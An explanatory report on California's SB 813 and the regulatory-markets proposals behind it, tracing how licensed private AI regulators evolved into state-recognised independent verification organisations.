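# Multistakeholder Regulatory Organisations for AI: California's SB 813 and Its Precedents

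## What is a multistakeholder regulatory organisation?

A multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO) is a private body that a government approves to write safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and to check AI products against them. The term comes from Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in March 2025. Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored the bill. The idea is older than the bill. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical article in AI Frontiers, credits it mainly to Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who writes about "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, a policy writer whose version, "private governance", Fathom turned into model bills.

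### One product, from application to certificate

Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, a company that had written driving software for autonomous cars and wanted to sell it in California could have taken the software to an MRO, but did not have to.

By then the state's Attorney General would have approved the MRO itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, sets out the steps. An applicant would have had to submit a plan covering its audit methods, its approach to high-impact risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its treatment of companies that passed but later fell short. The Attorney General would have weighed the plan, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, and then granted or refused a *designation*, in effect a three-year licence.

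The MRO would then have held the software to its own standards. A *standard* is a written statement of what a product or its maker must achieve or do. An outcome-based standard, such as "fewer than so many collisions per million miles", leaves the method to the company, whereas "fit two separate braking systems" prescribes the method. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* that MROs' standards would be public.

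To find out whether the software met them, the MRO would have carried out an *audit*, an outsider's examination of a product or of its maker's procedures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), gives an early example of an algorithm audit. American Airlines supplied a flight-booking program to other airlines in the 1980s, and an audit found that the program listed American's own flights first in any search, even when they were longer or more expensive.

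If the software passed, the MRO would have issued a *certification* that the product met its standards. The certificate would have had a stated scope and duration, and a large enough update would have required a new one. Certification would have given the company an affirmative defence (a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it) against suits for personal injury or property damage, unless the claimant alleged intentional misconduct. A company that stopped meeting the standards would have lost its certificate and, according to Fathom, its legal protection. An MRO that systematically departed from its plan or lost its independence would have risked losing its designation.

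Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after amendments had removed certification and the legal protection. The amendments also replaced MROs with "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state will recognise as expert in assessing AI risk. California therefore has no MROs, and it has not yet designated any IVOs, because the law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing them.

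### Four ways to regulate a technology

Licensing a private regulator is one of four broad arrangements for keeping a technology safe. The four differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who punishes violations.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules | The legislature in outline, a government agency in detail | The agency | The agency or a court, through fines, recalls or a refusal to allow the product on the market |
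| Industry self-regulation | Companies and their associations | The companies, sometimes with an outsider they hire | The association, if it has any sanctions; otherwise customers and public opinion |
| Lawsuits after harm | Nobody in advance; courts decide case by case what care the defendant owed | The injured person's lawyers and expert witnesses | A court, which orders the defendant to pay damages |
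| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the outcome; the private regulator writes the technical standards | The private regulator, which government checks in turn | The private regulator penalises the company or withdraws its certificate; government withdraws the regulator's licence |

In the US, government agencies set safety rules for medicines, cars and aircraft. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that drug regulators can draw on centuries of method and statistics, and car regulators on long experience of accidents and on mature engineering. Jack Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wants similar agency rules for AI. In a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as the model and argued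 that government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards. He would still leave the testing to qualified third parties, so agency rules can be combined with outside testing.

Self-regulation dominated AI policy in the 2010s. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 "soft law" programmes by 2019. These are codes and principles that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Not all came from companies. Most were fairly abstract, and they repeated the same few ideas, including transparency, fairness and privacy.

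People can sue over injuries caused by AI without a specific AI law, because California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". This is *negligence*, and the *standard of care* is the level of care a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee relied heavily on this point. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the bill, added that courts can already consider whether a company complied with good industry standards. An MRO's standards could therefore have mattered in court even without a special defence. But people can sue only after an injury, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whom the committee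 also quotes, warned that waiting for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI will almost certainly mean regulating too late.

Licensed private regulation can be compulsory or voluntary. In Hadfield and Clark's model, government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator but lets them choose which one. SB 813 of 2025 made participation voluntary and relied on the legal protection to attract companies. Both forms are narrow cases of what Ball calls private governance. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball uses the phrase for all governing outside formal government, including how families run themselves, and counts insurance and the institutions of the financial markets as examples. An MRO is a form of private governance that operates under a licence the state can revoke.

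### The two problems the model addresses

Hadfield and Clark justify the arrangement by two shortages, one in government and one in industry.

Government has what Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Part of it is the "pacing problem", which is that laboratories move faster than legislatures and bureaucracies. But the two think a faster legislature would not be enough. A machine-learning model is a product of training rather than of rules that a programmer wrote, and people put general-purpose systems to uses that the designers never tested. Nobody has the equivalent of the clinical trial or the crash test for such systems, so regulatory methods need research and development. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build these methods.

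Industry has the skill but no public mandate, which is the democratic deficit. Engineers have no special standing to decide how much risk to jobs, health or political stability a gain in efficiency is worth. Yet technical standards contain such decisions, and governments often leave those standards to private bodies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission ask private standards organisations to supply the technical detail, and a company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply with the Act.

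Under the proposed remedy, elected government decides what outcome it wants, and private specialists work out how to measure and reach it. Both parts of this arrangement met difficulties in practice. Licensing does not by itself create specialists. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report on a February 2026 workshop in Paris, acknowledges that the market for independent AI assurance has not yet appeared at scale, that industry demand is weak and that venture capital is hesitant. In a letter opposing a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations went further, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in avoiding compulsory audits, but their assessment of the market is close to Fathom's.

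SB 813 of 2025 gave government less to decide about the public mandate than the theory does. The Attorney General had to judge whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the March text did not define "acceptable". A coalition of civil-society groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, objected to this lack of direction. Fathom's later account of the model, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, expressly has a government authority set the outcomes, with feedback from the public.

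### How an MRO differs from a self-regulatory organisation

American finance already has private bodies with regulatory powers. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry membership body that writes and enforces rules for its own members under a government agency's supervision. Stock exchanges are SROs, and so is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, publishes SROs' rule filings in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) examined about 33,000 SEC filings in the Register and found that the vast majority were made on behalf of SROs.

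An MRO was meant to be independent of the industry it regulated, with AI companies as its clients rather than its members. This was intended to prevent *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. The Attorney General was to approve an MRO's plan for developing standards but could not modify it. The March 2025 text had no equivalent of the individual rule filings that the SEC reviews.

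The bill may not have secured this independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill gave the Attorney General no threshold or list of factors for assessing independence, and that each MRO would audit its own board and funding. It also expected that MROs competing for clients would face pressure to lower their standards. Fathom had told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify.

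A stakeholder is anyone whom a decision affects, so the word "multistakeholder" suggests a body in which consumers, workers, researchers and companies all have a voice. Fathom promised MROs with a wide range of stakeholders, for the sake of "effectiveness, fairness, and balance". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney described MROs more narrowly as panels of AI experts and academics. The bill required neither. It defined an MRO as an entity that the Attorney General had designated as an MRO and that did an MRO's work, a definition the committee called circular, and it reserved no seats for anyone. Its closest requirement was that each MRO include the representation of civil society in its yearly audit of itself.

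The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill excluded companies from MROs. TechNet, a technology trade association, asked the state to build on established standards bodies in which companies take part, such as the International Organization for Standardization. AI companies are stakeholders in the ordinary sense of the word, so the more strictly the state excludes them to prevent capture, the less accurate the term "multistakeholder" becomes.

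### From MRO to IVO

The amendments of 5 January 2026 replaced the term "multistakeholder regulatory organization" with "independent verification organization" (IVO), as shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions of the bill. The definition now covered a private entity, a nonprofit, an academic consortium or a "multistakeholder partnership", so "multistakeholder" described only one kind of applicant. The work stayed much the same at first, and an IVO would still have submitted a plan, certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates. A new state commission would have taken over the Attorney General's role, and the bill no longer offered the legal protection.

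Later versions of the bill kept the term IVO but changed its definition. By June 2026 an IVO was an AI auditor with the skill to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum; the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called such bodies "super-auditors". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is less demanding. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. IVOs do not issue certificates under the law, and companies are not required to hire them. The audits that define an "AI auditor" are also narrower than the driving-software example would suggest, because they assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A companion measure,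 AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

Outside the statute, the term "IVO" often keeps its fuller meaning. Fathom uses it for licensed bodies that award a seal of approval to models that pass and withdraw it from models that later fall short. The seal might also carry legal protection. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to engage licensed auditors twice a year, and it calls these auditors IVOs too.

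## How is a market of private regulators supposed to work?

Gillian Hadfield first described a market of competing private regulators in a 2017 book about law in the global economy. Clark and Hadfield (2020) applied the idea to AI in the preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, with commercial drones as their example. They first released it in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. The version that the law journal *Jurimetrics* published in 2026 keeps the mechanism but applies it to a harder case, the use of frontier models to make biological weapons.

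### From an outcome to a licence

A drone that steers by camera relies on image-recognition software, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to its input. In one published demonstration, a program correctly labelled a picture of a panda, but after researchers altered the picture slightly, the program labelled it a gibbon with nearly 100% confidence. If a government wanted to protect delivery drones from such attacks, Clark and Hadfield's model would work as follows.

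1. Government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum frequency of successful attacks on drones in service, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in safety.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence and show that their methods would achieve the outcome. They may be businesses or nonprofits, and government licenses several of them.
3. Every company that makes or uses the drones must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It chooses which one, and it can switch later.
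4. The regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements. It might, for example, keep a secret collection of attacks and test each drone's software against them before the drone goes into service. Its contract with the company, together with an authorisation from government, gives it the power to collect fines.
5. Government audits the results, for instance by attacking some drones itself. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the licence of a regulator that falls short.

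The licence is unusual because the government uses it to hold the private regulator to an outcome, whereas an ordinary outcome-based standard applies to the company itself. The regulator then tells the company what to do. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a company is in good standing with the government while it is in good standing with its regulator, and faces penalties if it fails to engage one. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, differs from this model because it has no competitors and the SEC approves its rules instead of measuring whether they achieve a set outcome.

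Clark and Hadfield want a market because they think AI regulation needs a research industry of its own. As a rough comparison, they note that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. The prospect of profit would attract investors to the regulatory side and give safety researchers a reason to leave AI companies and found regulators. These regulators could develop products that go well beyond written rules. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to find risky behaviour, and develop a way to change the cars' algorithms directly.

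Private regulators could also work across borders without a treaty on common standards. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes panels of people, like juries. One country licenses all seven, a second does not trust the panels, and a third does not trust checks on training data. A company that hires one of the statistical regulators can sell in all three countries, although each country may still set its own target.

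### Competition on cost

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, meaning how well a regulator achieves the public goal. A regulator that misses the required outcome is supposed to lose its licence, so even the cheapest one should be good enough. Companies can then shop around for the lightest burden without doing harm, and this pushes regulators to find cheaper ways to reach the same result. For example, training drone software to withstand attacks is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job. A regulator could win clients by reducing the expense or the loss in performance.

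This reasoning holds only where government can observe quality for itself. Otherwise a regulator can save money by checking less without risking its licence. Government also has to trace results to the right regulator. Self-driving cars overseen by different regulators share the same roads, so an agency would need to work out how much each regulator contributed to excess accidents. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking, government could audit random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients to see how much money laundering gets through. Crashes and suspicious payments happen often enough for an agency to compare their rate with a target, but there is no such rate for a disaster that has never happened.

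In their 2019 preprint, Clark and Hadfield allowed for some competition on quality. They thought that regulators might publish figures showing that they had improved safety more than their rivals, and that government might reward an advance with a period of exclusive access to part of the market. Regulators would then have a reason to exceed the licensed minimum, but government would need even finer measurements to know which of them to reward.

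Companies must also be able to switch regulators. If they cannot, the government will hesitate to close the one they use. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, and the preprint adds that a regulator might have to pass on a departing client's test results.

Legal services in England and Wales show what happens when switching regulators is hard. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves and oversees the regulators of lawyers instead of regulating lawyers directly. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, there were nine approved regulators, but most had grown out of the old professional bodies and regulated by title, such as solicitor or barrister. Each title requires its own training, so individual lawyers could hardly change regulators. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, and their customers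 were more satisfied. The regulators themselves changed little, which Clark and Hadfield attribute to the lack of real competition between them.

### The regulator in the middle

Hadfield and Clark's two "deficits", the technical and the democratic, explain why they put a private regulator between government and company.

Hadfield and Clark complain that the law does not tell AI developers in technical terms how their systems must perform. Canada's toy rules have this kind of detail. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has nothing comparable. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but lets the company decide what counts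 as fair.

China has written more specific tests. One of its standards requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A government can therefore write detailed AI rules. Hadfield and Clark accept that China's guidance is clear but say its effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

The democratic deficit concerns who makes the value judgements. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for the steam boilers that had been exploding on American riverboats. Hadfield and Clark observe that nobody needed to vote on those standards, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People do not agree in the same way about fairness, and no system can satisfy all the many statistical measures of it at once. Hadfield and Clark think that opening the standards committees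 to more participants would not solve this, because the members would still not answer to the public.

To connect the two deficits, Hadfield and Clark draw on the theory of regulatory intermediaries, which Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out in 2017. The usual picture of regulation has two parties, a regulator (R) and a target (T). The theory inserts an intermediary (I):

R → I → T

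An intermediary is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change what the target of regulation does. It may be an auditing firm, a charity that sets fair-trade standards or a national human rights body. Regulators use them because intermediaries are often better placed to apply and enforce rules and to monitor compliance, and can report back on how a rule works in practice.

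In a regulatory market, government is the regulator (R), the licensed private regulator is the intermediary (I) and the AI company is the target (T). Auditors and standards bodies already act as intermediaries for AI. Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators make a profit, to attract investment in new methods. They would tie each licence to a public outcome, to keep the political decision with government.

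A government keeps more of the value judgement when it states the required outcome precisely. Hadfield suggests that a government could pick one statistical measure of bias and set a maximum value for it. If it asks only for "fairness", each private regulator has to choose the measure, and so makes part of the value judgement itself.

### Licensed red-teaming for biological weapons

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Testers of an AI model try to get it to do things that its safeguards should prevent. AI companies already pay outsiders for this work. In 2023, Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study whether its systems could help people make biological weapons faster. Hadfield and Clark propose turning such contractors into licensed regulators.

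The government would first announce when it expects to license red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier model developer must have a paid contract with one. This requirement would apply to developers who release their models for anyone to download as well as those who keep them private.

Next, government would set the licensing criteria. Nobody yet knows how to quantify this risk, so Hadfield and Clark would begin with a general principle. A red-teaming company's work would have to justify "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model increase the existing ability of terrorists and other non-state actors to produce toxins that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention classifies as bioterror threats. Hadfield later put the outcome more simply, saying that the model should not raise the risk above the level that non-AI methods and tools already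 create.

An expert group would act as the licensing agency and decide what "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art" mean. It could give early guidance to companies planning to apply, then judge the first applications. It would then re-examine licensees' systems and performance, perhaps frequently at first. Hadfield and Clark expect the group to add more detailed requirements or specific metrics to the principle as it gains experience. They also expect the new market to attract larger donations to nonprofit testing groups, or to lead those groups to become businesses and raise capital.

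The example weakens the claim that competition on cost is harmless. A government cannot wait to count biological attacks the way it counts car crashes. Hadfield and Clark say the expert group would focus on outcomes, but the outcome here is confidence in a test. Suppose two red-teaming companies both report that a model is safe, but one has tested it far less thoroughly. The group could discover this only by examining their methods, which would require much of the expertise that government is supposed to lack.

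### A voluntary version for frontier companies

Even the 2019 preprint allowed for a voluntary start. Clark and Hadfield suggested that if legislators did nothing, drone companies could form a consortium, authorise independent regulators themselves and later hand oversight to a public agency. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) also makes participation voluntary, but has the government license the regulators from the start. Ball wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, though the views in it are Ball's own, and credits Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its largest sources of inspiration.

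In this framework, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts, and the commission licenses several private bodies. Each body publishes technical standards for safety and security. An AI developer may apply to any of them for certification and then undergoes an annual audit. In return it receives a *safe harbour*, legal protection for a company that meets a stated condition. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of negligence and other civil wrongs) for harm that users caused by misusing its models.

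Ball argues that regulation need not be a government monopoly and that competition could improve it. The private regulators would compete with one another, and some might specialise, for example in models that anyone can download. The scheme would also compete with existing law, because a developer could choose to stay out and risk being sued under that law.

The private bodies would certify companies, whereas SB 813 as introduced would have certified models and applications. Most proposals for frontier AI apply to any model above some technical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. Ball objects that the frontier moves, so today's threshold will soon cover ordinary models from small firms. Many thresholds also failed to cover the first models trained to reason at length, although these were plainly at the frontier. Developers update their models almost weekly, so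 a company is a more stable thing to regulate than a model. An auditor can also examine a company's internal models, research practices and security as well as the products it sells.

Ball limits the framework to software from frontier developers. It excludes self-driving cars and drones, which Hadfield and Clark use as examples, because Ball tentatively thinks existing law can deal with them.

The greatest difference is who sets the goal. Ball's commission would judge whether applicants were technically able to do the certifying they proposed, but would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would aim for a "heightened standard of care" and decide for themselves what that required. Legislators could add numerical targets once there was enough data, such as a target for the number of incidents causing injury or property damage. Until they did, the commission would have no measured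 outcome to guarantee quality while the bodies competed on cost.

Other safeguards have to do that work:

- The commission would audit each private body periodically before renewing its licence, and could revoke the licence of a body that behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a client's violations.
- If a body lost its licence, all its clients would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.
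- A body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. The protection would never cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.
- To keep the bodies independent, the law could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, bar recent industry employees from the boards, and cap the proportion of staff who came from the industry.

The collective penalty is Ball's main answer to a "race to the bottom", in which developers choose the most lenient certifier. It gives careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier that tolerates careless ones. But it may also make the commission reluctant to revoke a certifier's licence. If one certifier covered most frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield saw a similar problem with credit rating agencies, where so many financial rules depended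 on the agencies' ratings that the threat to withdraw an agency's official status was no longer credible.

Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection. The full safe harbour could apply only to harm below a limit, for example $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer might have no protection, or only a *rebuttable presumption* that it took reasonable care. A court must accept such a presumption unless the other side brings evidence against it. A presumption could also replace the safe harbour entirely, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

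Later writing has combined the two approaches. *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, Fathom's summary of an interview with Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, presents SB 813 as the legislative form of their proposal. However, the bill was closer to Ball's version in making participation voluntary and offering a legal reward. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman call the private regulators IVOs. They would have government set the outcomes and issue the licences, and they insist that only government can impose a minimum standard on everyone, but they look to incentives to create demand in the near term. A verified developer would be in a stronger position in court, might pay less for insurance, and could qualify for contracts that require verification.

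### Limits that the authors concede

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators. This is a problem for frontier AI, which has few developers. Ball counts their small number as an advantage because government can keep track of them, but it also leaves regulators few clients to compete for, and perhaps fewer still in a voluntary scheme.

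Private regulators might also help their clients cheat. Hadfield replies that a regulator caught doing so would lose its whole business, that its rivals have a reason to expose it, and that income from clients lets it afford expertise a public agency might lack. Hadfield therefore argues that capture is "probably not higher" than with public regulators, and may be lower. This argument is based on incentives, not measured rates of capture, and the main incentive, the threat of losing the business, works only if someone detects the cheating. Researchers have since simulated regulatory markets to explore the problem.

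Detection is the government's job, and Hadfield accepts that the model's integrity depends entirely on how well government regulates the regulators. Hadfield and Clark think this is easier than regulating the industry directly, because an agency might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The agency would still need money and its own technical experts, so the technical deficit would shrink but not disappear. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the oversight of Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes, as warnings of what happens when government delegates and then fails to supervise.

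Politics could make governments too lenient or too intrusive. A government may be unwilling to withdraw a licence, particularly if it fears losing a lead in AI to another country. After a serious accident, legislators may start to dictate technical details, and companies that expect this will have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark add that more layers of regulation could make it easier for dishonest companies to escape scrutiny, and that governments will need other tools against bad actors who get models that circulate freely online. Ball names corruption, excessive caution, inertia and needless complexity as dangers, and doubts that clever design alone can prevent them.

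There is no settled plan yet for putting a market of private regulators into practice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, 33 experts met in April 2024 to identify the main obstacles and work out practical steps.

### The two models compared

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Is joining compulsory? | Yes, but the company chooses its regulator and may switch | No |
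| Who sets the goal? | Government, as a metric or a principle | The private bodies, within a general aim of heightened care; legislators may add targets later |
| Can the private regulator fine companies? | Yes, with government authorisation | No such power proposed; it can withdraw a company's legal protection |
| What is the reward for joining? | No special reward; the law requires it | Protection from tort suits over users' misuse |
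| Whom does it cover? | Companies that build or use AI, in whichever fields government chooses | Frontier developers, as whole companies |
| What if the regulator loses its licence? | Its clients need another licensed regulator | All its clients lose their legal protection |

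## What did SB 813 propose, and what did California enact?

As introduced on 21 February 2025, SB 813 would have required occupational therapists to keep clients' records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March McNerney replaced the entire text with the MRO proposal. The official history on CalMatters shows seven more rounds of amendment before Newsom signed the bill.

Amendments changed SB 813's design twice. The 2025 version would have had private bodies write safety standards and certify products against them. The version as of June 2026 would have had a state commission write the standards and private auditors apply them. Under the enacted law, the state recognises auditors who are good at assessing AI risk, but it does not write safety standards for AI products.

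### The text of March 2025

The applicant's plan was the centre of the system, because an approved MRO would have had to carry out what its plan promised. Besides the terms of each certificate and the treatment of developers that later fell short, the plan had to explain:

- how the MRO would audit models and applications to confirm that their developers had used "heightened care" and followed best practices, both before and after release;
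- how it would deal with certain high-impact risks, namely cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or leave their developer's control;
- how developers would tell it about incidents, the risks they had found and what they had done about them;

- what data it would collect for public reports, and how it would protect trade secrets and avoid antitrust problems;
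- whether it would use outside security companies, such as red-teaming firms, and how it would train and certify them;
- how it would protect whistleblowers at certified developers;

- how it would report wider risks and benefits to society;
- how it would work with federal authorities and other states.

An applicant could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noticed that nothing in the bill would have stopped an MRO with such a plan from certifying products in other parts of the market.

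In judging a plan's quality, the Attorney General would have considered how rigorous the evaluation methods were and whether the applicant could develop measurable standards. The bill set no minimum for either. The Attorney General would also have had to "designate one or more MROs". A civil-society coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy read this as requiring the Attorney General to approve an applicant even if none met the requirements.

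An MRO would then have certified products, withdrawn certificates from products that no longer met its requirements, and kept its documents for ten years. Each year, it would have had to report to the Attorney General and the Legislature on what AI models could do, the resulting risks and benefits, and whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate. The report would also have included the overall results of the MRO's assessments, the fixes it had ordered, and whether companies had made them. The MRO would also have sent the Attorney General the findings of its yearly self-audit.

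An MRO could apply again when its three-year designation ran out. The Attorney General could revoke the designation earlier if:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the MRO systematically failed to follow the plan;
- a material change compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model or application that it had certified caused a significant harm.

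The ground about harm is closest to the outcome-based licence in Hadfield and Clark's theory, because the Attorney General could have acted on the result alone, without showing that the MRO had done anything wrong. But the Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill did not say how the Attorney General would monitor any of these things, apart from reading the MRO's own report and self-audit.

### The first objections and the first amendments

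The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 29 April 2025. Fathom and 21 individuals supported it. A group of academics and civil-society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while answering to government.

Groups that often disagree with each other opposed SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress represented business. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity represented consumer and public interests, and objected most to the legal protection for certified products.

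Several objections concerned the structure. The Chamber of Commerce thought the approving office should have technical expertise, which the Attorney General's office lacked. It also wanted objective criteria in place of phrases such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". The civil-society coalition thought the grounds for revocation were too narrow, because an MRO could keep its approval after misleading the state if it had not done so "materially", or after its certified products caused repeated harm if the harm was not "significant". The committee could not tell whether MROs would certify companies or products. In the March text, MROs certified a developer's "exercise of heightened care" but decertified models and applications.

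McNerney agreed to a set of amendments, which entered the text on 1 May:

- MROs would certify specific models and applications. This answered the committee's question.
- The Attorney General would write regulations, with input from stakeholders, that set minimum requirements for plans. This partly answered the complaint about missing direction, although the direction would come from the Attorney General and not from the Legislature. It also softened the ban on modifying plans, because the Attorney General could now say in advance what a plan must contain.
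- The Attorney General would write conflict-of-interest rules, under which MROs would report on their boards, their donors and their income from certification. The self-audit remained.
- The Attorney General could charge fees to applicants and MROs. Several groups had doubted that the office had the resources for the job.
- The legal protection became weaker, changing from an affirmative defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

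The Attorney General stayed in charge, however, and the grounds for revocation did not change. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0, with three members not voting.

On 12 May the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The committee's analysis gave no total cost, but listed "potentially significant" work for the Department of Justice in designating MROs, and possible costs to the courts if the presumption made lawsuits more numerous or complex. On 23 May the committee held the bill back, and the official record gives no reason. California's legislative session lasts two years, so McNerney could revive the bill in January 2026.

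### The rewrite of January 2026

The 5 January text gave the Attorney General's role to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission within the Government Operations Agency. The Governor would have appointed six of its eight members, including people who understood small AI companies and frontier models, and people who represented civil society, workers and research institutions. The other two would have been the Attorney General and the state's Director of Emergency Services, or their deputies. The text would have barred members from working for AI companies, from owning shares in them except through investment funds, and from taking a job with an IVO for a year after leaving.

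The amendments introduced a specialist commission, which addressed the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about technical expertise. They also removed the legal protection, as the consumer groups had asked.

The private bodies, now called IVOs, kept most of the MROs' work, but their plans had to be more exact. For each risk that it intended to verify, an applicant had to propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk;
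- metrics, and target levels for them;
- the data behind those targets;
- a way to check that certified products continued to meet them.

Under the January text, each private body would thus have proposed its own definition of "acceptable", which the commission could accept or refuse but still not modify. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, government should decide what is acceptable. The bill also dropped the fixed list of high-impact risks, and each applicant would instead have addressed the risks in its own field of expertise.

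The commission would have compared the IVOs' standards, kept a public register of them, advised state agencies that buy or regulate AI, and reported to the Legislature every two years. It could have revoked an IVO's designation because of harm only if a verified product caused a "material harm" of the kind the state had designated that IVO to check for.

All seven opponents from the April hearing still appear in a Senate floor analysis from later that month, which CalMatters reproduces, along with two new ones, the Abundance Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. TechNet now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", and companies did have less to gain from a certificate without the legal protection. Fathom replied to the general criticism by citing similar arrangements, such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets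 American accounting standards, and LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings.

The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 5–2 on 22 January, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later. Senators had little information about the cost. The floor analysis repeated the 2025 estimate, which concerned MROs and a legal presumption that were no longer in the bill, and gave no figure for the commission.

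### June 2026: the state would write the standards

In the Assembly, McNerney partnered with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and had authored AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. The 16 June text departed much further from the MRO model than the January text had. A commission would now write the standards for assessing AI, and private auditors would apply them.

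The bill proposed two tiers of standards. A *minimum compliance standard* would test whether an AI system was safe, effective, reliable and secure enough to comply with state law. An *advanced safety standard* would test whether a system "substantially exceeds" that minimum, follows emerging best practice and achieves demonstrable results. For example, if a state law required chatbots to respond properly when a user mentioned suicide, an auditor might have used a minimum standard to check that a chatbot did so. An IVO might have used an advanced standard to check for evidence that the chatbot protected users far better than the law required. Independent experts could propose advanced standards, but the commission would evaluate them.

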